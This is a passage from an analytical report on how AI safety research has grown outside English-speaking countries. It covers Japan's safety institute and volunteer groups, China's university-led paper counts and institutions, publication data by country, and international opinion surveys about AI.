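Japan also has a strategy, at least for AI in general. Its cabinet adopted a national AI plan in December 2025, and six months later the government drafted a revision that took account of cyberattacks using advanced models, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. By November it was preparing to declare that Japan should rank behind only the United States and China in AI, as *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported. According to the reply, though, Japan lacks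 a particular safety problem for its researchers to make their own.

### The state institute's $56 million

The Japan AI Safety Institute offers a separate test because its funding rose suddenly. Koskinen reports an increase from ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. The new sum is almost 27 times what Koskinen wants for all the other groups combined, and Koskinen says none of it reaches groups concerned with existential risk.

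Government papers support the scale of the increase, though not the exact figure. *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, the Cabinet Office's summary of the initial budget for fiscal 2025, lists ¥600 million for AI safety as a whole. A later Cabinet Office table lists ¥24 billion for AI governance, with "fundamental strengthening" of the institute as the first item. That total also covers work on disinformation, rules for robots and training in South-East Asia, so ¥8.8 billion for the institute is plausible.

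The economy ministry (METI) wrote in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) that the AI Safety Institute had lacked the staff and budget to do its job properly. In a related plan, *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), METI linked a stronger institute to safety trials in robotics, because worries about AI risk could hold back industrial use. Funding for these purposes was unlikely to go to an independent researcher studying deception in language models.

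The Japan AI Safety Institute's own account of its work is consistent with much of what Koskinen says. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes no grant programme. The institute's partners are five national research bodies, and more than 30 organisations take part in its working groups on robotics, health care, data quality and certification. In a July 2026 presentation, the institute said the members of these groups come primarily from the private sector (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Most of its publications are guides for businesses, including one on how to appoint a chief AI officer.

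Some of Koskinen's other claims are less well supported. Koskinen writes that nobody beyond the institute's industry partners can use the budget, but the institute also did joint research with Kyoto University and released a testing tool that anyone can download for free. Koskinen also says that many of the institute's leaders remain executives at large technology companies. The presentation confirms an outside job only for the director, Akiko Murakami, who is a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. The reply's author, who belongs to the volunteer community, works at a company with an institute contract. A little of the state's money may therefore support people in AI safety groups through their employers, even if none goes to the groups.

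The institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 at its British counterpart, and the cabinet has ordered it to double in size. In its annual report, the institute complains of a shortage of AI specialists, limits on civil-service pay, and a structure involving so many ministries and partner bodies that it struggles to decide quickly. So the Tokyo institute is well funded but cannot find enough people, while Koskinen counts about 60 researchers in Japan who work on AI safety for almost no pay.

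Low pay can hardly be the only reason these researchers don't apply for the institute's jobs, since they currently earn nothing from their research. The jobs probably require fluent Japanese, which would exclude many of the foreigners in the community. The work may also put some researchers off, because the institute defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency. Someone who wants to study how models might deceive their developers may not want to write a guide to data quality. Koskinen adds that talented people who did join ran into bureaucracy.

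This counts against the idea that any large sum for AI safety will bring more people into the field. It is much weaker evidence against Koskinen's plan, because the institute never offered its money to those groups. The evidence is also early, because the institute could have spent very little of the increase by the time of the annual report in March 2026. METI's plan for the supplementary budget dates from January of that year.

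### Foreign residents and events in Japanese

Much of the activity so far has involved foreigners. Only 20% of attendees at the 2024 conference were native Japanese speakers. Most attendees lived in Japan, but most were not Japanese nationals. The organisers put migrants at about 2% of the country's population.

The organisers suggested that Japanese people who would not enjoy a conference in English may have stayed away, or that foreign residents may be more interested in AI safety than Japanese people are. A lack of publicity in Japanese is probably not the reason, because they had translated the website and press releases and written directly to many Japanese universities. They had also considered simultaneous interpretation but found it too expensive. Attendees with weaker English found the talks harder to follow but were about as satisfied as everyone else, perhaps because they valued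 the conversations more. These findings don't cover people who did not attend.

Comparing two groups in the same city is more informative. AI Safety Tokyo holds its seminar in English, and on its page *勉強会しませんか* it notes that ALIGN runs study groups in Japanese. ALIGN had roughly 100 active members, who talked online mainly in Japanese, while AI Safety Tokyo had 13 regulars. Language cannot account for the whole difference, because posting in an online workspace takes less effort than going to a seminar in Shibuya, and ALIGN's leaders include well-known Japanese academics. But the group where people can speak Japanese is larger, as the language explanation predicts.

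According to Takahashi, ALIGN also ran a contest for scenarios about superintelligence with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's main academic association for AI. An English-speaking study group would have found that hard to arrange. Some ALIGN webinars have foreign speakers, and attendance at these may have grown. The event page for *ALIGN Webinar #1 Dr. Dan Hendrycks on the history of CAIS* lists 17 people, and the one for *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy* lists 61. However, anyone could join online from abroad, so some of these people may not have been in Japan.

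Language is still an obstacle for organisers. Koskinen describes a fragmented community with mixed levels of English and Japanese, and politicians who would like to learn about AI risks but have too little to read in Japanese. TARA Tokyo looks for students who can follow a technical course in English, but finds few English-speaking student groups to recruit from.

If most of the 35 researchers were foreigners who like living in Tokyo, the $2.1 million grant would add to AI safety research in Japan but do little to bring in Japanese students. This is quite likely, since Koskinen reports that dozens of people in the field would rather live in Japan than in London or the United States. A funder who mainly wanted Japanese participation might do better to pay for interpreters, a course in Japanese and a doctoral supervisor at a Japanese university.

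### Caution, optimism and affinity with machines

People who know Japan well have made nearly opposite claims about its culture. Koskinen calls it cautious, but a year earlier AI Safety Tokyo's organisers had called it "very accelerationist", meaning keen to develop AI as fast as possible. Koskinen tries to combine the two by saying that the Japanese are also optimistic about technology. If so, "Japanese culture" could explain either high or low interest in AI safety, and it is more useful to look at how people behaved when somebody offered them the subject. (Surveys of the wider public are a separate source of evidence.)

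The 2023 conference's organisers thought religious assumptions made people in Japan less worried about superintelligence. Yet when they surveyed attendees afterwards, most expressed urgency and concern about alignment and wanted to direct their research towards it. The attendees had chosen to come, and enthusiasm can fade after an event, so the survey doesn't show what most Japanese researchers think. But it suggests that two days of argument fairly easily changed whatever assumptions the attendees had brought with them.

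The claim about affinity with machines has better support. The agenda, *Event details*, lists talks by Hiroshi Yamakawa on "digital sapience" and by Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, on consciousness. But Rob Long, one of the Western speakers, talked about AI sentience at the same session, so the interest was hardly unique to Japan.

In January 2026 the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) opened a chapter on "intelligence symbiosis". Its founding manifesto expresses the hope that humans and AIs will flourish together and protect each other's well-being, and in the same sentence calls for "averting catastrophic risks". The people who wrote and signed it evidently feel both affection for machines and fear of disaster. ALIGN's members have also done mathematical work on how language models discover structure in data, which would be an ordinary topic for AI safety researchers in Berkeley.

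The Tokyo lawyer who doubted that abstract arguments would ever catch on in Japan may still be right about the general public. AI Safety Tokyo's seminars have covered self-improving AI and a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within three years, but their audience is small and follows such debates in English. ALIGN's scenario contest presented a similar subject to Japanese AI researchers within their professional society, and finding out how many of them entered could help test the lawyer's prediction.

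## China: growth through universities and the state

Unlike Japan's mostly unpaid researchers, China's leading safety groups work mainly in universities. Chinese researchers published 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026. ML4Good does not appear to have held a camp in mainland China, though Chinese participants attended its Singapore camp. Foreign charities also face legal hurdles in mainland China. China is therefore the best available case of safety research growing mostly without the bootcamps and foreign grants found elsewhere.

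### Counting the papers

The figures come from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation missing from the 2022 head-count. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), its staff built a database of papers and preprints released since April 2023. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures from the July 2026 edition.

| Period | Frontier AI safety papers | Key research groups |
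|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 a month on average | 13, with a lower bar for inclusion |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 a month on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 in the month | |
| April 2026 | 57 in the month | 28 |

For the 2024 edition, Concordia's staff included a paper if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and it dealt with "frontier" models, mainly large general-purpose models and AI systems for scientific research. They left out papers on data security, autonomous weapons, and protecting model weights from theft. Alignment was the most common subject. Few of the included papers dealt with interpretability, partly because much Chinese work on it used smaller models.

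The database probably exaggerates the growth because it includes only work on frontier models. A professor who had studied attacks on small image classifiers for years and switched to large language models in 2023 would appear to be new to safety.

The 2024 and 2026 figures also measure slightly different things. The first is a six-month average and the second is a single month's count, which a conference deadline could inflate. However, one busy month is unlikely to account for a rise from 15 to 57. The growth of all Chinese research on large models over the same two years matters more. If that also nearly quadrupled, safety research grew only because the whole field did, and its share of researchers' attention stayed the same.

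The number of groups is a better sign of lasting commitment, but it is harder to compare over time. Concordia looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually direct the research, and in 2024 called a group "key" if one of them had at least three papers in the database. The earlier list had a lower threshold, so the fall from 13 groups to 11 does not mean that interest declined. Concordia removed five groups for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. If the threshold was still three papers in 2026, the rise to 28 is real, though three papers are easier to reach when everyone is publishing more.

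None of this shows how many people work on AI safety in China. Many people who write safety papers spend most of their time on other work. If each of the 28 groups had the equivalent of five full-time safety researchers, which is only a guess, the total would be 140. That is about an eighth of the 2025 worldwide head-count, which probably excluded most of these researchers.

Concordia promotes international cooperation on AI safety, and evidence that Chinese scientists care about the subject helps its case. But it published the database behind the 2024 edition, so sceptics can check which papers it counted.

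### Professors, companies and state laboratories

Of the 28 key groups in 2026, 20 were at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. The 11 key groups in 2024 were mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. Eight of them had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper prize at a leading conference, or who ranked among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field.

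These established researchers added safety to their work and could take on students straight away. A student at Tsinghua or Fudan University could join a group whose head already published on safety, an option the Turing Seminar's students in France did not have.

Companies contributed less to the 2024 list, and some of the company groups had ties to the United States. One was at Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory of an American company. Another was at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but its safety researchers were based in the United States, so a count by residence would exclude them.

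Chinese AI companies also publish few safety test results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and nine had one by the day of release. The companies may have tested models privately, and publishing test results is different from doing research, but there is little public evidence that the companies drove the growth.

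Some Chinese companies are now doing more on AI safety. Thirteen signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026, and ByteDance had a new safety department by October, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

The universities' role is hard to separate from the state's. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. But a government decision to promote AI safety can't explain the first rise in papers. The monthly number had already more than doubled by July 2024, when the party leadership gave the subject its most prominent endorsement by calling for a system of AI safety supervision. The state probably contributed more by funding strong computer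 science departments, whose professors could choose a new topic.

### Concordia AI and foreign influence

Concordia AI is the closest Chinese equivalent of the field-building groups in other countries. Its *AI Safety in China #1* describes Concordia as a social enterprise that advises on AI safety and governance, supports safety communities in China and promotes international cooperation. It also says that no government or political group funds Concordia. That does not rule out foreign philanthropy, so international field-building may have contributed to Concordia's work.

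In spring 2026 Concordia AI was about to add seven people, nearly doubling its 2025 head-count, for work including research, events and safety testing, according to its *AI Safety in China #26*. Much of its work is bringing senior people together. It runs a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the 2026 speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Earlier that year it helped to organise a workshop in Munich on preparing for crises caused by advanced AI. In October a delegation briefed OpenAI's technical staff in San Francisco, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026).

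Concordia also tests models itself and publishes the results on a monitoring platform. Training people seems to be a smaller part of its work than it was for EffiSciences or BAISH. The spring 2026 newsletter lists workshops, conference talks and a research paper among Concordia's recent activities, but no course.

An organisation of this size is unlikely to have created 28 research groups, but it could have introduced professors to the subject or to one another. A single conversation with the head of a large laboratory might lead to more research than a ten-day camp for students, though nobody seems to have measured the effect of such contacts.

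The influence of foreign ideas is easier to trace. A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Singer and colleagues argue that invitations to international meetings then made the subject respectable. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. That November China signed the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Laboratories in China also worked on problems first posed elsewhere. For example, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia tried to improve Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic that trains a model to follow written principles.

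Some of those meetings were also field-building, but aimed at famous scientists rather than students. Concordia counted only eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to spring 2024, and just two focused on frontier safety. China seems to have taken many of its ideas about AI safety from abroad, but few of its teachers and little of the money for salaries.

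### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit, a coalition of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose Chinese name puts development before safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that the association's members presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

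Three people connected with Tsinghua University were central to building the association. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Xue Lan studies AI policy and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, does not appear on the association's website but wrote a newspaper article about its launch. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also took part, and five months earlier had shown a slide at the United Nations about a similarly named network.

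The member institutions include Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Another ministry body, which provides services to industry, is also a member even though it had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests.

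The association represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models, though several members test them separately. Several Chinese groups had competed to become the national institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that a coalition spared the government from choosing among them.

Analysts disagree about how much the association matters. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, call its launch a significant victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. They find that its leading experts are genuinely concerned. One of those experts, Yao, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in the global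 discussion.

AI Frontiers points out that the new association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It would presumably need such a website to draw Chinese students into the field. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that there was still no body in Beijing with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and listed the association as one of many organisations with an interest in the matter.

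These judgements are compatible, because the founders can be sincere and still have little power. Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the association's influence at home. The association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The conference also produced a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event called the plan's implementation unclear. This is a respectable result for an organisation without staff, but the association is still far from controlling what companies release.

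The association is weak evidence of wider participation because it brought together institutions already working on AI and created few, if any, research posts.

### Content safety, security and catastrophic risk

One objection to the Chinese figures is that much of the work has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Chinese term for AI safety also covers AI security, which includes protecting data and defending systems against hackers. Chinese regulators often use it for content safety too, which means keeping chatbots from producing material the government considers harmful. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required safety assessments mainly of politically sensitive content.

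*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) reports that CAICT's testing platform checked models' outputs in 2024 for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". A company must get onto a government list before it launches an AI product to the public, and the list had more than 6,000 approved companies by March 2026. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of vendors that offer to help with the paperwork. The vendors' staff might describe their work as AI safety, but few people at MATS would describe it that way. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that officials began work in July 2026 on another benchmark, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

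The objection is much weaker for the paper counts, because Concordia excluded data security and most other security work. The 2024 edition does include watermarks for AI-generated text and methods of detecting deepfakes, which are not closely related to catastrophic risk. It also includes a test from Tianjin University for power-seeking in language models, and one from Shanghai AI Lab with questions on biological and chemical harms. Many other papers are hard to classify by purpose, because a technique that stops users from tricking a model into writing political satire may also stop them from getting instructions for a nerve agent.

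State bodies have also begun to address catastrophic risks. In February 2026, CAICT added model deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. In March, China's main standards body for AI safety set up a dedicated working group under Zhou Bowen, who called for efforts to anticipate frontier risks.

What these bodies will do is less certain. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The standards body included the safety of AI agents among its six priorities for 2026 but did not name deception or loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated think tank accepted the possibility of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen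 soon.

How much participation has grown therefore depends on who is counted. The number of university papers on frontier safety rose several times over, even by Concordia's fairly strict definition. Many people at companies and regulators could also be counted as working on "AI safety", but most of them probably do compliance and security work.

### Little money outside institutions

People who want to do safety research in China without joining a university, company or state institute have few sources of money. Nick Corvino, who writes about the subject for ChinaTalk, argued in October 2026 that independent researchers have "basically no money", because China has little philanthropy for them and few established full-time posts. EconoTimes found no figures on how much these researchers receive.

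Chinese charitable organisations and Red Cross bodies received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion, roughly $2 billion, went to scientific research. Nobody has published how much of the research money, if any, supported AI safety. Companies gave more than three quarters of all donations, so a funder like Coefficient Giving, which draws on one couple's fortune, would be unusual in China.

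Foreign donors can't easily fill the funding gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or carry out temporary activities through a Chinese partner. In the second case, the money must go through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. A university can manage this much more easily than a few students who want to rent a house for a ten-day bootcamp, and Corvino argues that the rules push safety work towards established institutions.

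China's AI safety community seems to have developed after research groups had formed at its best universities. In France and Argentina, volunteers and student groups came first, and research posts remained scarce. The essay *dorms for ai safety*, written by someone who lives between London and Beijing, criticises the lack of a central hub in China where people in the field gather, although the country has Concordia, a Beijing safety institute and a group called OCASC. An AI safety hub opened in Beijing in July 2026, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes the launch, which the podcast's host attended.

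### Supply without bootcamps

Chinese professors with a free choice of topics went from 6 AI safety papers a month to 57, which they would not have done if Chinese values or academic norms made the field unattractive. The strong cultural explanation therefore fits the evidence poorly. Some professors surely followed fashion or funding, but so did some researchers in Berkeley.

A narrower cultural claim holds up better. Effective altruism is the usual way into the field, and if it had little appeal in China, culture may have closed that route without making the research unattractive. The essay *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, from May 2023, calls effective altruism "a toxic brand in China" and blames the idea of altruism itself. It recommends paying researchers very well to do respectable work, such as interpretability, and letting them tell their friends. Something like this happened, except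 that the researchers already had university salaries and mostly chose alignment.

China is also evidence against the strong language explanation, but weaker evidence. Computer scientists at Tsinghua read and publish in English, so the barrier was never high for them. Their students can discuss the work in Chinese with a supervisor who has read the English literature. One bilingual professor can therefore give a laboratory of twenty the access to English research that a reading group in Osaka would need translators to get. This suggests that countries with such professors can get around the language barrier fairly cheaply, but it is weak evidence about people outside elite universities.

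The network explanation fits the association better than it fits the research. The association's founders had foreign contacts and used them. An ordinary doctoral student in Shanghai didn't need to know anyone in Berkeley, because the student's supervisor and salary were in China.

That leaves supply in the broad sense of mentors, posts and computing. Chinese universities had all three, and safety research grew once some of the mentors became interested. It grew without many fellowships or paid organisers, so field-building programmes like those in France or Brazil can't be necessary everywhere. They may still be necessary in a country such as Colombia, where few leading technical researchers live and no existing laboratory is likely to take up safety research.

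The Overseas NGO Law makes the Chinese case a little more informative. The law took effect in 2017, before most of this field-building began, and legislators did not write it with AI safety in mind. Foreign programmes were therefore scarce in China for reasons unrelated to local interest in AI safety, which is one feature of a natural experiment. The comparison is still poor, because China also had one of the world's two largest AI industries and there is no similar country without the law.

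Surveying the senior authors on the 57 papers from April 2026 would help explain why they took up safety research. If most turned to it after ChatGPT or because a grant became available, China's growth owed little to field-building of any kind. If many first took the subject seriously at a dialogue with foreign scientists or a Concordia event, a small amount of field-building aimed at professors may have achieved more than the paper counts alone can show.

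## The countries compared: published research and public attitudes

Most published figures on AI safety groups outside English-speaking countries come from their organisers, and no two groups count the same things. International opinion surveys and databases of academic articles measure many countries in the same way. They weren't designed to evaluate field-building, so they don't always fit the question, but organisers' funding doesn't depend on the results.

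### What the database counts as AI safety

The widest publication data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what their makers intend in real use, with few harmful side effects. This covers alignment, monitoring and control, robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs change or someone tampers with them), explainability, bias and testing.

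The definition is deliberately broad and would probably include a paper that explains how an image model detects pneumonia. It excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means, most work on privacy, and most public policy research, including most of CeSIA's current policy work.

Staff could not read every article, so they trained a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, they labelled 2,806 articles by hand from their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these and agreed with the staff's labels 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords, to label thousands more articles roughly, and trained a statistical model on the result.

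In a test against the hand labels, about 73% of the articles the model tagged as AI safety were correctly tagged, and it tagged about 80% of the articles it should have. The wrongly tagged and missed articles nearly cancel out in a worldwide total, but they may not for a single country, for example if its researchers often use "robust" to describe ordinary engineering.

Some of the rules also used an article's year of publication. If those rules made recent articles more likely to count as safety research, part of the measured growth comes from the method. That should affect all countries about equally, so comparisons between countries are more reliable than the growth rates.

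An article counts for every country where an author's employer or university is based, so an Indian researcher at Berkeley adds to the American total rather than the Indian one.

### Ten countries, 2019 to 2024

ETO lists the ten countries with the most AI safety articles and publishes equivalent figures for all AI research. The last two columns below come from dividing one set of figures by the other.

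| Country | Safety articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Safety's share of AI articles grew | Safety's share over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 times | 1.2% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 2.1 times | 1.5% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | | | |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 70% | 1.6 times | 2.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 1.7 times | 3.9% |
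| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | 1.7 times | 3.4% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 14% | 2.0 times | 1.6% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 1.5 times | 3.2% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 11% | 1.9 times | 2.9% |
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 1.2 times | 4.5% |

Australia is not among the ten countries with the most AI articles, so there is no figure for its AI research as a whole. Argentina and Brazil are not in the table, so each had fewer safety articles than Japan, which had 931. The publication data therefore can't be used to compare Buenos Aires with the Condor Camps.

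Volunteers in France began training students in 2022, earlier than in most places. France ranks below Germany and Italy by growth in safety articles, but the order of the three countries reverses when they are ranked by growth in safety's share of AI research. From 2019 to 2024, French safety output grew to 2.09 times its initial level, while French AI output hardly grew, reaching 1.11 times. Safety's share of French AI research therefore rose to 1.9 times its 2019 level.

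Neither ranking is good evidence of the camps' effect. If French safety output grew at a steady rate, it rose from about 130 articles in 2019 to about 270 in 2024. With 30 fewer articles in 2024, France would have had the same percentage growth as Germany. The classifier's error rate implies that around 70 of the 270 articles don't belong in the count, so misclassification could easily explain the difference in growth between the two countries.

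The French programmes were also too small to noticeably affect these totals. Even if ten graduates of the early camps had each published an article from a French institution in 2024, a remarkable result two years after they started learning the subject, French growth without those articles would have been about 101% instead of 109%.

Japan's volunteer field-builders had almost no funding, and their conferences and study groups involved a few hundred people at most. Yet safety's share of Japanese AI research doubled, growing about as fast as in China and slightly faster than in France. This is probably both because Japanese professors moved towards safety without much help from field-builders and because ETO's definition of safety research mainly covers subjects that the field-builders weren't promoting.

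### India's fifteenfold rise

India's percentage growth in safety articles from 2019 to 2024 was more than 20 times that of the United States, largely because India started from a low base. Assuming steady growth, India's annual output rose from about 65 articles to about 1,000, and the United States' from about 1,500 to about 2,500. Both increases were roughly 1,000 articles, compared with about 1,700 in China.

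Safety research in India still grew faster than the country's AI research as a whole, which tripled. On the same assumption, safety's share of Indian AI articles rose from around 0.4% to around 2%. The American share went from about 4% to about 5%, so India was catching up but remained well behind.

Indian field-building began only in 2023 and was too small to explain this increase. Even if every participant had written a paper by the end of 2024, those papers would have made up only a small fraction of it. More likely, Indian universities, which were publishing far more AI research anyway, took up popular topics such as explainability and bias.

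Indian safety articles were also cited less than those from most other countries, with an average of 13 citations against 48 for American ones. Averages put a fast-growing country at a disadvantage, because newer articles have had less time to attract citations. ETO also counts how many articles were among the most cited 10% of their year, which allows for this difference in age. About 4% of India's articles were in that group, compared with about 14% for both the United States and China, and 10% for Germany.

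Singapore, by contrast, published too few safety articles to appear in the main table but had 165 in the most cited tenth, more than India, Italy or South Korea. At least one in six of its articles was therefore highly cited. This fits the argument the engineer made in Tokyo that Singapore has built a strong field, though it doesn't show whether the government's strategy was the reason.

### Was there ever a shortage?

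By ETO's measure, researchers outside English-speaking countries already did a lot of safety work. Safety made up a larger share of AI research in Germany than in Britain or Canada. The Technical University of Munich was among the ten most productive organisations, and the German engineering company Robert Bosch was among the ten most productive companies. Bosch makes car parts, so much of its safety work is probably about whether vision and driving systems fail in unusual conditions. Few people at MATS would consider that their subject, but a robustness researcher in Munich has many of the skills MATS looks for.

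In the 2022 and 2025 head-counts, by contrast, most of the field is in the United States and Britain. In ETO's data, American organisations appear on 21% of safety articles and British ones on 4%. These shares are somewhat too low because many articles lack information about where their authors work.

ETO defines AI safety research much more broadly than Concordia AI does. Assuming steady growth, ETO's data imply about 175 Chinese safety articles a month in 2024, while Concordia AI found about 15 a month that spring under its narrower definition. If the ratio is similar elsewhere, more than nine in ten of ETO's articles have little to do with the most advanced AI systems. France and Japan would then each produce perhaps 20 articles a year on catastrophic risk, few enough that a good fellowship could noticeably raise the number. Nobody has published a count of such articles for either country.

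The data are also poor evidence about the language explanation. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its country tables include only articles with an English title or abstract, so an article published wholly in Japanese is missing. ETO also has particular trouble getting Chinese-language publications. The tables can show that researchers who publish in English turned to safety in many countries, but not how many others would have done so if they could have worked in their own language.

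### Three years too early

ETO's period starts in 2019, three years before most of the programmes began. Some of the growth in every country must have happened before 2022, and research started since then often takes a year or two to appear. An Argentine scholar who started with AISAR in 2025 could not have affected the figures.

Worldwide, AI safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share of AI research therefore nearly doubled at a time when camps and fellowships outside the English-speaking countries barely existed. A country whose share doubled between 2019 and 2024 may have been continuing this trend.

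Older editions of the data don't solve this problem, because ETO has changed its methods too much between them. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the American share of safety articles at 40% for 2017 to 2022. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put it at 30% for 2018 to 2023, and the latest figure is 21%. If these figures were comparable, the American share would have nearly halved in two years, which can't be right, because each period overlaps with the next by five years.

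Data changes described in ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explain at least part of the fall. ETO corrected millions of author affiliations, which lowered some countries' counts, and dropped a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of its publications.

CSET has released a dataset that would allow a better comparison. It shows how the classifier labelled individual articles published since 2010, so a researcher could project each country's 2015 to 2021 trend forward and check whether output after 2022 exceeded it. The researcher could also count only articles that mention alignment, deception or loss of control. This would still miss much of what new entrants produce, because posts on the Alignment Forum don't count as articles, and work by an unpaid researcher in Tokyo who lists no institution would not add to Japan's total.

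### Surveys that disagree about which countries are worried

If culture keeps people out of AI safety, one might expect the public in those countries to worry less about AI. The most useful figures are in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

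| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Local AI safety activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | Largest field in the world |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | Little known |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | Condor Camps, now closed |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | Second main centre of the field |
| Argentina | 39% | 41% | 13% | BAISH and a funded scholarship |
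| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | Camps and university courses since 2022 |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | Camps and an online course since 2023 |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | Volunteer groups with little money |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | Courses and fellowships since 2023 |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | A state institute, few figures on other groups |

The survey left out China, Colombia and Singapore. The percentages for India total only 74 because about a quarter of respondents chose none of the three answers. Fewer than half of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI, so the low figure for concern partly reflects unfamiliarity. Trust may matter too, since 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 44% of Americans.

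Pew has since repeated the survey in 37 countries. It questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries and growing in some places. People in rich countries were also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). The Economics Observatory had already found a link between income and pessimism in the 2025 data.

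Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that people in English-speaking countries, the most nervous in the earlier Ipsos survey, were still unusually negative about AI in 2026. YouGov found the same division in nine Western countries in August 2025. In the four English-speaking countries, 31% to 36% of people expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

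The surveys often contradict each other. Italy tied with the United States as the most worried country in Pew's 2025 survey, well ahead of Britain, but in YouGov's survey Italians were less negative than the British. Brazil ranked fourth for concern in Pew's survey. Yet when the British research firm Public First asked people in 15 countries in 2026 whether AI would make society better or worse, Brazilians were the fourth most positive (GZERO Media, 2026).

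The wording of the question can even change whether the world as a whole seems worried. In Pew's 2025 survey, more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in only two of the 25 countries, Israel and South Korea. But when Gallup asked about feelings towards AI in 2026, positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) still reported high levels of worry in Western countries, so the two surveys give similar results on where people worry most. They differ on what a typical person feels, perhaps because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited.

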